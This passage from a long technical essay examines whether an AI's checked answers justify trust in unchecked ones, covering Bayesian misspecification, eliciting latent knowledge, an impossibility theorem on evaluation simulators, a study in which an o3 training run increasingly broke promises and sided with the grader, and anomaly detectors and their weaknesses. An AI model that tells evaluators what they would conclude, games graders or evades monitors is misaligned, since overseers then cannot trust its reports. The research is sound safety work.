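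The procedure did better than the best single hypothesis available to it under the logarithmic score, which rewards a forecaster for giving high probability to what happens. It failed on tests of how large its errors were and whether it estimated that size accurately. In the version published three years later, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) call the cause *hypercompression*, meaning that the posterior's weight lies on hypotheses that are each far from the truth, though their average is much closer. Somebody who checked only the logarithmic score would have been wrong to expect equally good answers to other questions about the same data.

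Their remedy, SafeBayes, makes the procedure learn more slowly. It raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. To choose η, SafeBayes goes through the data in order, predicts each point from the earlier ones, and keeps the η with the best total score. It scores each hypothesis separately and averages the scores, so bad hypotheses don't score well just because their average predicts well. In one example with 100 data points, it chose an η of about 0.4. SafeBayes did far better than the standard method when the noise assumption was false, and nearly as well in most tests when the assumption was true.

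Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their data to cause trouble, and say that whether real data behave this way needs further study. In supplementary material to the 2017 paper, they say that SafeBayes can't handle every problem that misspecification causes. SafeBayes would not help the office by the river, because if two hypotheses give every reading the same probability, their likelihoods remain equal after SafeBayes raises both to the same power.

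### Bayesian averages of neural networks

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, studied a failure caused by non-identification. Ordinary training produces one setting of a network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many settings drawn from the posterior. The researchers used a slow sampling method that follows the posterior closely, so the results mostly reflect Bayesian averaging rather than the shortcuts people use to compute it.

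They cite results on small photographs in ten categories. When the test photographs resembled the training photographs, the Bayesian average beat a single network by over 5 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the Bayesian average got 44% right and the single network got 69%. In their own tests on handwritten digits, adding fog or changing the brightness reduced one Bayesian version's accuracy to the level of guessing, while a group of ten separately trained ordinary networks stayed above 90%.

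The digits also show how this happens. The corner pixels are black in every training image, so their value is zero and the weights a network gives them don't affect its prediction. The training data therefore contain no evidence about those weights, and their posterior is identical to their prior. Each network in the average has random weights for the corner pixels, which make no difference until noise turns the corners of an image grey. Each network then multiplies the grey values by its random weights, and the results affect its prediction. The single network avoids this problem because training moves its weights towards their most probable values, which are zero for the corner pixels.

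Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any weighted sum of inputs that stays constant across the training data, such as two pixels whose values always add up to the same number. They distinguish this from misspecification because their hypotheses included a good one, the single network's weights, but the data did not narrow the posterior down to hypotheses like it.

They also tried a different prior, which keeps weights small in directions where the training images don't vary. It helped in most tests but did not fully solve the problem. The new prior is still a default, though a better one for these images. If grey corners had carried information about the digit, ignoring them would have been wrong, and nobody could have learned that from the training data.

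The experiments used small networks because the sampling takes so much computation, and a fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the Bayesian average was overconfident. But several cruder methods were more accurate on the altered images than careful sampling was, so a closer approximation to the posterior isn't always an improvement.

### Detecting the problem and breaking the tie

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a program that looks for misspecification and tries to repair it. The program weights a pool of candidate models by Bayes' rule and compares the best one's predictions with the data. If the errors are too large, it prompts a language model to propose new candidates. One test was to find formulas for the speeds of simulated chemical reactions. After 15 experiments, the program had the correct formula for one reaction, with an error of 0.002 against a pass mark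 of 0.05. For another, it had settled on a formula of the wrong form, with an error of 0.115, while a rival method passed with 0.018.

This kind of check would soon expose the reasoner with the coin, who expects 80 heads in 100 tosses and gets 55, but not the office, whose forecasts match the readings.

Murphy's program also chooses its own experiments. Murphy notes that models with latent variables typically can't be identified from passive observation, and that interventions can separate explanations that fit the same passive data. The office could test the gauge in a tank of shallow water on 100 days. If it read "high" on 20 of them, the odds of a 20% fault rate against a 10% one would rise by a factor of about 85. The office would then have good grounds for the answer of 36%, although nobody had looked at the river. Experiments may still not identify the true mechanism, because different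 latent models can make similar predictions, so Murphy scores the program on its predictions for new experiments instead.

Ordinary records are sometimes enough. Suppose the office installs a second gauge of the same kind, and the two gauges develop faults independently. They can disagree only when the river is low and exactly one of them is faulty. If the river is high on 10% of days and each gauge is faulty on 20%, they disagree on 29% of days. If those two rates are swapped, they disagree on 14%. The office can therefore use a log of both gauges to work out the fault rate, how often the river is high, and the answer to the unchecked question, so the carry-over premise is sound in this case.

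This depends on the faults being independent. If a power cut can make both gauges read "high" at once, nobody can tell a joint failure from a high river using only logs of the two gauges. Semantic anchoring has the same problem. A statement's connections to other records do less to determine whether it is true when the errors in those records have a common cause, as with the villagers who copied one another.

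### Replies from the Scientist AI design

Bengio and colleagues exclude misspecification by requiring that at least one of the theories under consideration be correct. They support this by making the class of theories broad enough to include anything that people can express in natural language, mathematics or computer code of any length. Every theory in the class starts with some weight, so the Predictor, unlike the office, would never rule out a fault rate of 20% in advance.

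But a wider class also contains more hypotheses that fit the same data, so widening it makes non-identification more common. The choice among those hypotheses then depends on the prior, which here favours short descriptions. If weight halves with each extra bit, and the truth takes ten more bits to write down than a rival that predicts the same observations, the truth starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight, and those observations never change that ratio. The success of simple theories in science is some reason to accept such a prior, but that success was on questions that people could check.

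Bengio and colleagues mention one pair of models that their framework can't tell apart. In one, an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds, and in the other it is the reverse. Failing to distinguish those two is harmless, but it would matter if the models differed on whether the gauge keeper is honest. Bengio and colleagues also require that, in the limit, the data be as informative about the causal model as all potentially observable facts would be. A log of gauge readings alone doesn't meet this requirement if somebody might one day measure the river. Even data that met it would settle questions about intentions and other unobservable matters only as far as the observable facts can, and two hypotheses may imply the same observable facts.

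Abstention is a better reply to non-identification. When hypotheses that fit the data disagree, P_n averages over them, so its answer may be uncertain enough for a cautious operator to hold back. Abstention works if the prior spreads its weight over the rival hypotheses, but an average can also hide a disagreement. Suppose one theory gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, another gives it 50%, and the data can't separate them. If the prior gives the second theory 5% of the weight, the average is about 2.6%, so a 5% limit would allow the action. Bengio's 2024 rule, which rejects an action if any plausible theory predicts serious harm, would block it as long as a theory with 5% of the weight counts as plausible.

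Abstention does little against misspecification. The office that trusts its gauge completely considers no rival hypothesis, so it has no reason to doubt or abstain.

Finally, the guarantee is relative to P_n, so a Predictor that returned the office's 71%, or the trusting office's 100%, would count as both accurate and epistemically cautious. Bengio and colleagues say that whether P_n recognises the relevant hazards is a separate question, which their theorems don't settle.

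A mistake in P_n can be as systematic as a deception, even though it isn't one. The office overestimates the chance of a high river by the same amount after every "high" reading. A guardrail with the opposite mistake would underestimate a danger every time it came up. Anyone who relies on such a guardrail needs a reason to think that P_n is close to the truth on that question, and a good record on the gauge readings doesn't provide one.

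## The objection that checked answers do not reveal how a network answers the rest

A network can work out what is true and still give a different answer. The errors in the previous section came from missing evidence or false assumptions, and even a perfect reasoner would have made them. This objection concerns a later step, in which the network turns its internal computation into an answer. The checked answers may look the same however the network does this.

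### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues use the example of a vault that protects a diamond to introduce the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A network called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions for the vault's equipment, and predicts what the camera will show next. Software searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video.

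Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The video then seems to show a safe diamond, and the search may pick a plan that lets this happen. But the predictor has to account for the photograph to predict the video correctly, so its computation probably contains the information that the diamond is gone.

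To get this information, Christiano and colleagues add a second output, the *reporter*, which shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer. A *direct translator* would do well in this training by finding the predictor's representation of the diamond's location and putting it into words. A *human simulator* would also do well, by working out what a person watching the video would conclude. After an obvious theft, both answer "no". When the photograph covers the lens, the translator still answers "no" but the simulator answers "yes".

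Christiano and colleagues assume in this example that the predictor reasons by Bayes' rule, so exact Bayesian inference doesn't prevent the failure. The human simulator satisfies the sameness premise of the shared-mechanism argument, because it answers every question the same way. Its procedure is reliable only where people are reliable, and nobody can tell from its record that it uses this procedure.

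As with the gauge readings, a longer record of checked answers doesn't help. Someone who starts out thinking the two reporters are equally likely will still think so afterwards. Mistakes in the training answers make things worse, because training then favours the simulator. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 videos, the simulator's answers match all 10,000 labels, while the translator's match only 9,950.

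### Harder training cases

An obvious remedy is to train on cases that fool people. One person could operate the vault and try to deceive a second person who watches the video. The operator knows what happened and can supply the right answer. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that people could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the same wrong answer, and training corrects the reporter.

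But the correction might not produce a translator. A reporter that simulates a more patient observer, who checks all hundred flaws, also gets all the operator's cases right. It fails only on tricks that no person would think of, so no operator can put them into the training data.

AI assistants could teach the operator more about the world and so extend the range of tricks. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would close the gap with a reasonable amount of computing power. Training finds patterns that predict well whether or not anybody can explain them, and turning those patterns into science that people understand might take much more computation than finding them did. They also consider having people adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, but that model might have no variable corresponding to a diamond, in which case people could use it to label only the video itself.

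These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, even an unlikely one. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy cases would answer the hard ones honestly, since the predictor has already located the diamond. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

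### Which reporter is simpler

A preference for simple networks might separate the two reporters even if the data can't. The simulator seems to need a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only needs a way to find the relevant information in the predictor. If the model of human reasoning takes a million bits to write down and the translation takes ten thousand, a penalty on length favours the translator. But a larger predictor might represent the room atom by atom, and if translating from atoms to diamonds takes two million bits, the same penalty favours the simulator.

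A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. The translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, but in a very large predictor it may have to check a great many variables to answer a simple question. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this approach, because a clever choice of training problems might make simulating a person take so much computing time that the penalty favors the translator.

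They also suggest penalising a reporter that works equally well with many different predictors. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a Chinese translator by secretly playing them a recording in Japanese. If the translator carries on smoothly, they are making it up. A human simulator could pass this test by memorising its own predictor and answering with nonsense whenever it is paired with a different one. Memorising the predictor is easy if it has a short description.

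### An impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues formalize this worry as a theorem. They describe training with a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram distinguishes facts about the world, the system's decisions, and the score that training tries to raise. Arrows into a decision show what information the system has when it decides.

In their weather example, a system receives a question and a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine influences these measurements, which inform the answer. The score can depend only on what the developers observe. Since nobody measured the sunshine, it can't directly affect the score, and the developers can't directly reward a correct answer about it.

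A system is *robustly capable* if its way of answering earns the highest expected score under every change in the environment. It adjusts its answers if, for example, the reports start coming from a hotter country, where the average temperature is 20°C instead of 10°C, or the anemometer jams, as in the earlier example. An answer is *honest* if it is the one the system considers most probable, even when it turns out to be false. A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time is honest when he repeats one of their mistakes.

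The theorem adds an evaluator, who gives full marks to any answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. It has three conditions:

- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training.
- The evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside training.
- The training method might produce any system that is robustly capable in the training situations.

Under these conditions, the method may produce an *evaluation simulator* instead of an honest system. This term is broader than "human simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person.

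The proof compares two scoring rules. The honest rule rewards the answer that is most probable given the system's information, and the evaluator's rule rewards whatever the evaluator would say. Because the evaluator is always right in training, the same answers get top marks under both rules there. A system that does perfectly under the evaluator's rule in every possible situation therefore also does perfectly under the honest rule in training, so the method might produce it. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, that system gives the same wrong answer.

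A companion theorem covers evaluators whose mistakes in training are ones a system can learn to predict. Suppose they mark every dry day as sunny, but 10% of days are dry and overcast, and a system can identify these days from the temperature. An honest system scores 90%, while a system that predicts the evaluators' answers scores 100%. Every robustly capable system is then an evaluation simulator, so greater capability makes the problem worse. Mistakes without a pattern need not have this effect, because the honest answer may still have the highest expected score.

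### What the theorem covers

The theorem shows only that developers can't be certain that a system is honest. It holds even if a training method produces an honest system in 999 runs out of 1,000, provided the developers can't rule out the remaining case.

The theorem's third condition, indifference, matters most. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two systems if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either. If two systems behave identically in training, feedback that depends only on behaviour gives developers no reason to expect one rather than the other. The theorem would not apply to a method that reliably favours honest systems, but developers would need grounds for believing that a method does this. Those grounds might come from a penalty on computing time or from looking inside the network. Mechanistic anomaly detection, for example, looks inside the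 network and flags an answer if it came from a different mechanism than the answers already vetted.

The formal results also concern systems that state a single best guess, such as "the sun is shining", whereas Bengio's Predictor gives probabilities. The idea of the proof carries over easily, since two ways of assigning probabilities can agree throughout training and differ elsewhere, but Friedl and colleagues do not prove a version for probabilities. They assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables and use the same words for them. Without that assumption, it is harder even to define an honest answer.

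Friedl and colleagues extend their results to the Scientist AI in one sentence, where they cite the 2025 paper and note that the results apply to systems that aren't agents. This seems right, because the proof needs only answers and scores, and a system without goals has both. But a design also has to meet the theorem's conditions, and in the training that Bengio and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper, the score does not reward agreement with an evaluator. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.

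### Scoring answers that nobody can check

The Predictor's training can score answers about latent variables against the priors and likelihoods, unlike the weather system's training, which can't score an answer about the sunshine. Two networks that agree on every checked query but disagree about latent variables can therefore get different scores in the Predictor's training. Bengio and colleagues add that if the Explainer's reasons don't support the conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent with each other and the network will get a worse score.

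However, a network might keep all its probabilities consistent and still use sentences with the wrong meanings. In the original river example, the priors are 0.2 for a high river and 0.1 for a fault. Suppose a network swaps two sentences, using "the river is high" to mean a fault and "the gauge is faulty" to mean a high river. After a "high" reading, it gives "the river is high" a probability of 36%, "the gauge is faulty" 71%, and both together 7%. These figures are consistent, since at least one of the two must be true and 36 + 71 − 7 = 100.

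Whether training detects the swap depends on what the score includes. If the designers have fixed 0.2 as the prior for "the river is high", the swapped network contradicts it and scores worse. If the network has to learn both rates from the gauge readings, the swapped version predicts those readings equally well, so consistency alone can't detect the swap. A score that only P_n can satisfy would penalise both versions. With equal prior weight on the two possibilities, the right answer is the 54% from the previous section, so training would push the network towards an answer that reflects uncertainty about which possibility is true.

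"The diamond is in the room" is more likely to come to mean "people would conclude that the diamond is in the room". This change could survive paraphrase, translation and negation. Suppose that, for some suspicious plan, the statement has a probability of 0.2 under the literal meaning and 0.99 under the other. An operator who requires a probability of at least 0.95 will still reject the plan unless P_n gives the wrong meaning at least about 95% of the weight. Ambiguity about meaning therefore does little harm to a cautious operator, as long as the reported probability reflects it.

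Semantic anchoring, which relies on a statement's links to other records, should shift weight towards the literal meaning. Suppose the records include a theft that fooled everybody for a year, until a jeweller examined the stone. The literal meaning accounts for the jeweller's finding better than "what the guards believed", which doesn't account for it at all. But "what people would conclude after a full investigation" also accounts for it. This meaning differs from the literal one only when no investigation would ever uncover the truth. The records contain no discoveries of such cases, for the same reason that the vault's operator couldn't supply them.

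Bengio and colleagues also rely on training to favour short descriptions. This resembles the hope that a penalty on length would favour the direct translator, and it is open to a similar doubt. Much of the Predictor's training consists of explaining why people wrote what they did, so it has to model them anyway, and a variable for what they would conclude may add little length. But the Predictor also has to separate facts from beliefs to explain people's mistakes, and the design words the two differently. This makes a wholesale confusion of the two unlikely where the data contain many mistakes that somebody later exposed. The protection is much weaker on subjects where people's mistakes are never exposed.

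In 2021, Christiano and colleagues considered a similar defence, which compares a reporter's answers across many situations and penalises suspicious patterns. For example, a reporter's answers might include tampering in one situation but not in a nearly identical one where the tampering is harder to see. They suspected that some false set of answers would always pass, because otherwise the checks would be enough to establish the truth. But they called this argument far from conclusive, and thought that with some check, honest answers might take much less computation than consistent false ones.

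Bengio and colleagues concede that a network may also have internal representations that it never puts into sentences. They argue that safety doesn't require a full solution to this problem, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and networks that make such errors should be rare. The human simulator is a hard case for this argument because a single rule produces all its errors, and they fall on exactly the plans that fool people. Bengio and colleagues agree that a systematic change of meaning in line with some harm would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare.

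### Whether training favours the evaluator

The theorem does not establish which system training is likely to produce. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about language models trained by reinforcement learning, where an automated grader scores the model's work. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically, so developers can't use a good record to distinguish them.

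The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed the models' beliefs by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of computer code and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader likes, the model is following the grader. The documents give the grader and users opposing preferences because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be less reliable, since models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test.

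To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that version.

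They then applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while its choices between the other parties changed much less. The rise was clear on short programming problems, but results on some other tasks were mixed.

Another test made the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then gave it a task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The documents now told one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and told the other copy the reverse:

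| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test in which the model could falsify reports showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested a model trained by Redwood Research, another safety organisation, on coding tasks the model could pass by tampering with the tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In a second pair of models, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

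The trend over time comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the invented documents may also have had unintended effects on the models. The tests measured coding style and honesty under pressure, not whether a model reports what it has inferred about a hidden fact. The results don't show that o3 contains a human simulator, but they make 50-50 odds seem too generous for systems trained to satisfy a grader, because that training can strengthen a tendency to follow the grader without any sign of this in the ordinary record.

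The result applies less directly to the Scientist AI, whose design excludes rewards for pleasing anyone. That removes one pressure to adopt the evaluator's view, but a Predictor could still learn the wrong meaning from the text it is trained to explain. Researchers might detect this with a version of the same experiment, in which two copies of a Predictor get the same measurements but opposite accounts of what experts concluded from them. Expert opinion is evidence, so the answers should differ somewhat. If they differed just as much when the documents also revealed that the experts had been deceived, the answers would reflect expert opinion instead of fact.

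## The proposal to trust only answers produced by the vetted computation

People can look inside a network for the mechanism that produced its answers, which a good track record can't show. Developers could then apply the shared-mechanism argument to one answer at a time, without assuming that the network always computes its answers the same way.

Christiano described this method, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge). It was published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also published the example of the diamond and the camera.

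### The normal reason for an answer

In the vault example, developers start with a *trusted set* of situations in which the camera shows the diamond and people are sure it is there. The network's predictions for these situations are very regular. Millions of pixels form an image of a diamond, which is consistent across several cameras and hardly changes from one frame to the next. Something about the network's weights and the situations in the trusted set must explain this regularity. One possible explanation is that the network represents a stable arrangement of atoms, which reflects the same light in every frame.

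The network then predicts that the camera will show the diamond under some new plan, and the developers test whether the same explanation covers this prediction. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The video looks the same, but the normal explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. It would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom, because atoms normally stay in place when little disturbs them, and here the robber moved all of them.

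Ordinary outlier detection looks for strange inputs, but the strangeness of an input doesn't determine whether a network handles it in the usual way. In one of ARC's examples, a model answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. That answer may be based on the first statement or the second. If it was based on the first in every trusted case, a good detector would flag an answer based on the second, even though the questions and answers look alike.

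A real network probably has many reasons for the same prediction, and the trusted set may include a few thefts. ARC therefore has the developers choose a number ε, larger than the share of trusted cases in which the diamond appears for a bad reason. They consider every collection of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases, and flag a new answer if any of these collections fails to explain it. Suppose three reasons account for 70%, 29.95% and 0.05% of the cases, and ε is 0.1%. The first two together account for 99.95%, which is above the required 99.9%, so the detector flags any answer that depends on the third.

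This rule works badly when there are many small reasons. If 1,000 reasons each account for 0.1% of the cases, the developers can leave out any one of them, and the detector flags every answer that depends on a single reason.

### What counts as an explanation

ARC looks for *heuristic arguments*, which are estimates based on default assumptions that new information can overturn. They don't have to be proofs, or anything a person could read. The most important default is that two quantities are independent unless there is a known reason why they aren't. If one part of a network is active on 30% of inputs and another on 40%, the default estimate is that both are active on 12%. If someone then points out that the weights make the second part active whenever the first is, the estimate rises to 30%, and this fact becomes part of the explanation.

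ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, defines an explanation of a trained model more exactly, as a *mechanistic estimate* of its loss, the score that training tries to lower. The estimate has to come from the model's structure. Running the model on 1,000 inputs and counting the errors doesn't qualify, because it assumes that the model treats other inputs similarly. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, says that ARC usually uses "mechanistic" to mean not making this assumption. By this standard, a good record has to be explained, and only the explanation gives people a reason to trust answers outside the record.

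### How much researchers can explain

So far, ARC can explain only very small trained networks. AlgZoo includes several that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has 10 parameters (numbers adjusted during training) and handles lists of two. ARC worked out from these parameters that the model errs only when the two numbers are almost equal, which happens about once in 13,000 lists. This estimate is very close to the measured error rate, and reaching the same precision by running the model would take tens of thousands of trials.

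ARC more or less understands a model with 32 parameters, while large language models have billions. The next model it studied closely has 432 parameters, handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what some of its internal units compute, such as one that keeps track of the largest number so far. But it could not use this to estimate the model's accuracy as well as simply testing the model would.

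ARC has made more progress on networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) presents a method for calculating such a network's average output without running it. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, how the activations (the numbers that the network's units produce) are distributed. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also estimate the probability of events too rare for sampling to find with a similar amount of arithmetic, sometimes with an error under 30%. The full proofs are in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026).

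This method doesn't track the structure that a network acquires during training. ARC hopes to record that structure as it forms and feed it to the estimator, but has not yet managed to.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a shift towards the concrete goal of predicting networks' outputs better than random sampling does. The work on random networks followed that shift. Anomaly detection has meanwhile become a low priority. According to the *Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the author can't say how it would work.

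Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but he gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the networks.

### Detectors that measure resemblance

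Since nobody can explain large networks in this sense, researchers have built detectors that test for something easier. They check whether the network's internal state resembles its state on the trusted set. The simplest version takes four steps:

1. Run the network on the trusted set and record the activations at one layer.
2. Calculate their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together.
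3. Record the activations x for the new answer, and calculate their *Mahalanobis distance* from the average, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).
4. Flag the answer if the distance is above some threshold.

The covariance matrix matters because each activation may be in its normal range while the combination is unusual. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same ordinary distance from the average. But the Mahalanobis distance is about 2.1 for (2, 2) and 8.9 for (2, −2), because it is unusual for one activation to be high when the other is low.

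Activations also reflect many things about a question that don't affect the answer. *Attribution-based* scores are meant to measure only what does. For each component of the network, they estimate how much replacing its activation with its average would shift the network's output toward "yes" or "no". The detector then compares this list of effects with the lists from the trusted set. This is closer to Christiano's idea, because two answers with similar lists depended on the same components to a similar extent.

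Another approach is to train a *probe* using only the trusted set. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations as input and outputs a verdict such as "true" or "false". Developers can use the probe's verdict directly or look for unusual patterns in the verdicts of probes at different layers.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses *influence functions*, which estimate how a model's output would change if a particular example had counted for more in training. If the trusted examples have little influence on a new answer, the answer probably comes from a different mechanism. Real trusted sets will contain some mistakes, so the paper also tests trusted sets that include some of the anomalies the detector should catch. Performance declined only gradually as the share of anomalies rose to 5%.

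### Fake diamonds in computer code

To test a detector, researchers need anomalies they can identify with certainty, so they usually create them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets in which several measurements can all be wrong at once. One is a version of the vault in short Python programs. A program puts a "Diamond" object in a list, and later lines try to steal or protect it. Three measurements then check the list for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". In one example, the code replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock and rigs the measurements for shine and the word "Diamond".

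The detector gets 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, every measurement indicates that the diamond is present when it is gone. The usual score for such tests is the *AUROC*, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen real diamond above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

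Four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, but the other collections were harder. One contained stories written by GPT-4 about an AI that has to earn a certain profit and may deceive the auditors instead. Probes trained only on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate fake profits above real ones. The best technique used cases in which the measurements disagreed, which often indicates a failed attempt at tampering. In another collection, the detector had to recognise computer functions that pass their tests but are wrong, and the trusted set contained only functions of up to four lines. No technique did nearly as well as a probe that Roger and colleagues had trained on the true answers.

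### Models that err for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to use a faulty rule when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a sum counts as correct under Bob's rule only if its first digit is one too high. They trained each of eight models on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 quirky models.

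They built their detector using only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. They trained probes on these questions, recorded the probes' outputs at every layer, and used the Mahalanobis distance to tell Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95. Scores on most tasks were close to 1, but three tasks had lower scores, including one about book authorship, where scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.88.

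These results had a weakness. Every normal example contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed by noticing a different name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names that were not in the trusted set. For the one detector they compared both ways, this made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except one. The table gives the average AUROC over the detectors for four of the tasks:

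| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Adding numbers | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Judging whether a city has over 30,000 people | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned to treat the two characters differently on all four tasks, but the detectors mostly missed the difference on the last two. The city task was especially hard because the correct answer was usually "yes" for the easy questions and "no" for the hard ones. No detector worked well on every model and task.

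Attribution-based scores did not do clearly better than plain activations. With the same outlier measure, both reached 0.85 on Mistral, but on Llama attribution scores reached 0.73 and plain activations 0.76. Several activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on almost exactly the same tasks, so running more of them would add little. Attribution scores followed this pattern less closely and sometimes worked where activations were uninformative, but simply combining the two didn't improve the results.

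Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and the detectors picked out Bob's answers about as well then as when he was wrong. This is what mechanistic anomaly detection should do, but it also means that anyone who rejects flagged answers will sometimes reject correct ones.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, an earlier report from the same group, EleutherAI, found that detectors did better when they judged whole batches of answers instead of single ones. Judging batches would help someone decide whether to withdraw a model, but not whether to trust a particular answer.

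The models in these tests were small, and the faulty rules were simple. The models also had no mechanism for hiding the anomalies, and detectors generally do worse against a model trained to evade them.

### What a detector does to the odds

Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms if anomalies are rare. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 comes from a different mechanism, and the detector catches 95% of these but also flags 5% of normal answers. For a million answers, the numbers are:

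| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 anomalous answers | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 normal answers | 49,950 | 949,050 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 flagged answers, or about 2%, are anomalous. But discarding the flagged answers lowers the rate of anomalies among the accepted ones from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000. The detector is therefore useful to an operator who can do without 5% of the answers. It is less useful to one who wants to investigate the flagged answers, because about 53 of every 54 will be false alarms, and for unchecked queries the investigator may not be able to tell which one is the real anomaly.

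Existing detectors are further from this standard than their AUROCs suggest. If a detector's scores for normal and anomalous answers follow bell curves of equal width, catching 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms requires an AUROC of 0.99. At 0.95, the average that Mallen and colleagues reported, the detector catches about 75% at the same false-alarm rate, and 1 in 3,800 accepted answers is anomalous. At 0.85, roughly the best average for Mistral in the 2025 tests by a detector trained only on the trusted set, it catches about 43%, and 1 in 1,700 accepted answers is anomalous, which is not much better than with no detector.

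An AUROC also doesn't determine where to set the threshold. Developers can set it so that the detector flags 5% of a new batch of checked answers. But unchecked queries are often harder or less familiar, and normal answers to them may look less like the trusted set. If the detector flags 40% of these normal answers, the operator loses 40% of the answers, and only about 0.2% of the flagged ones are anomalous. Mallen and colleagues warn about this problem, but their own scores aren't affected by it because an AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

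### Where the 95% would come from

Someone who relies on the 1 in 19,000 figure has to know that the detector catches 95% of anomalies on unchecked queries, and they can't learn this from its log of flagged answers. If the detector caught only 50%, it would flag 50,450 answers per million instead of 50,900, a difference of less than 1%. Yet the rate of anomalies among accepted answers would be ten times as high, about 1 in 1,900.

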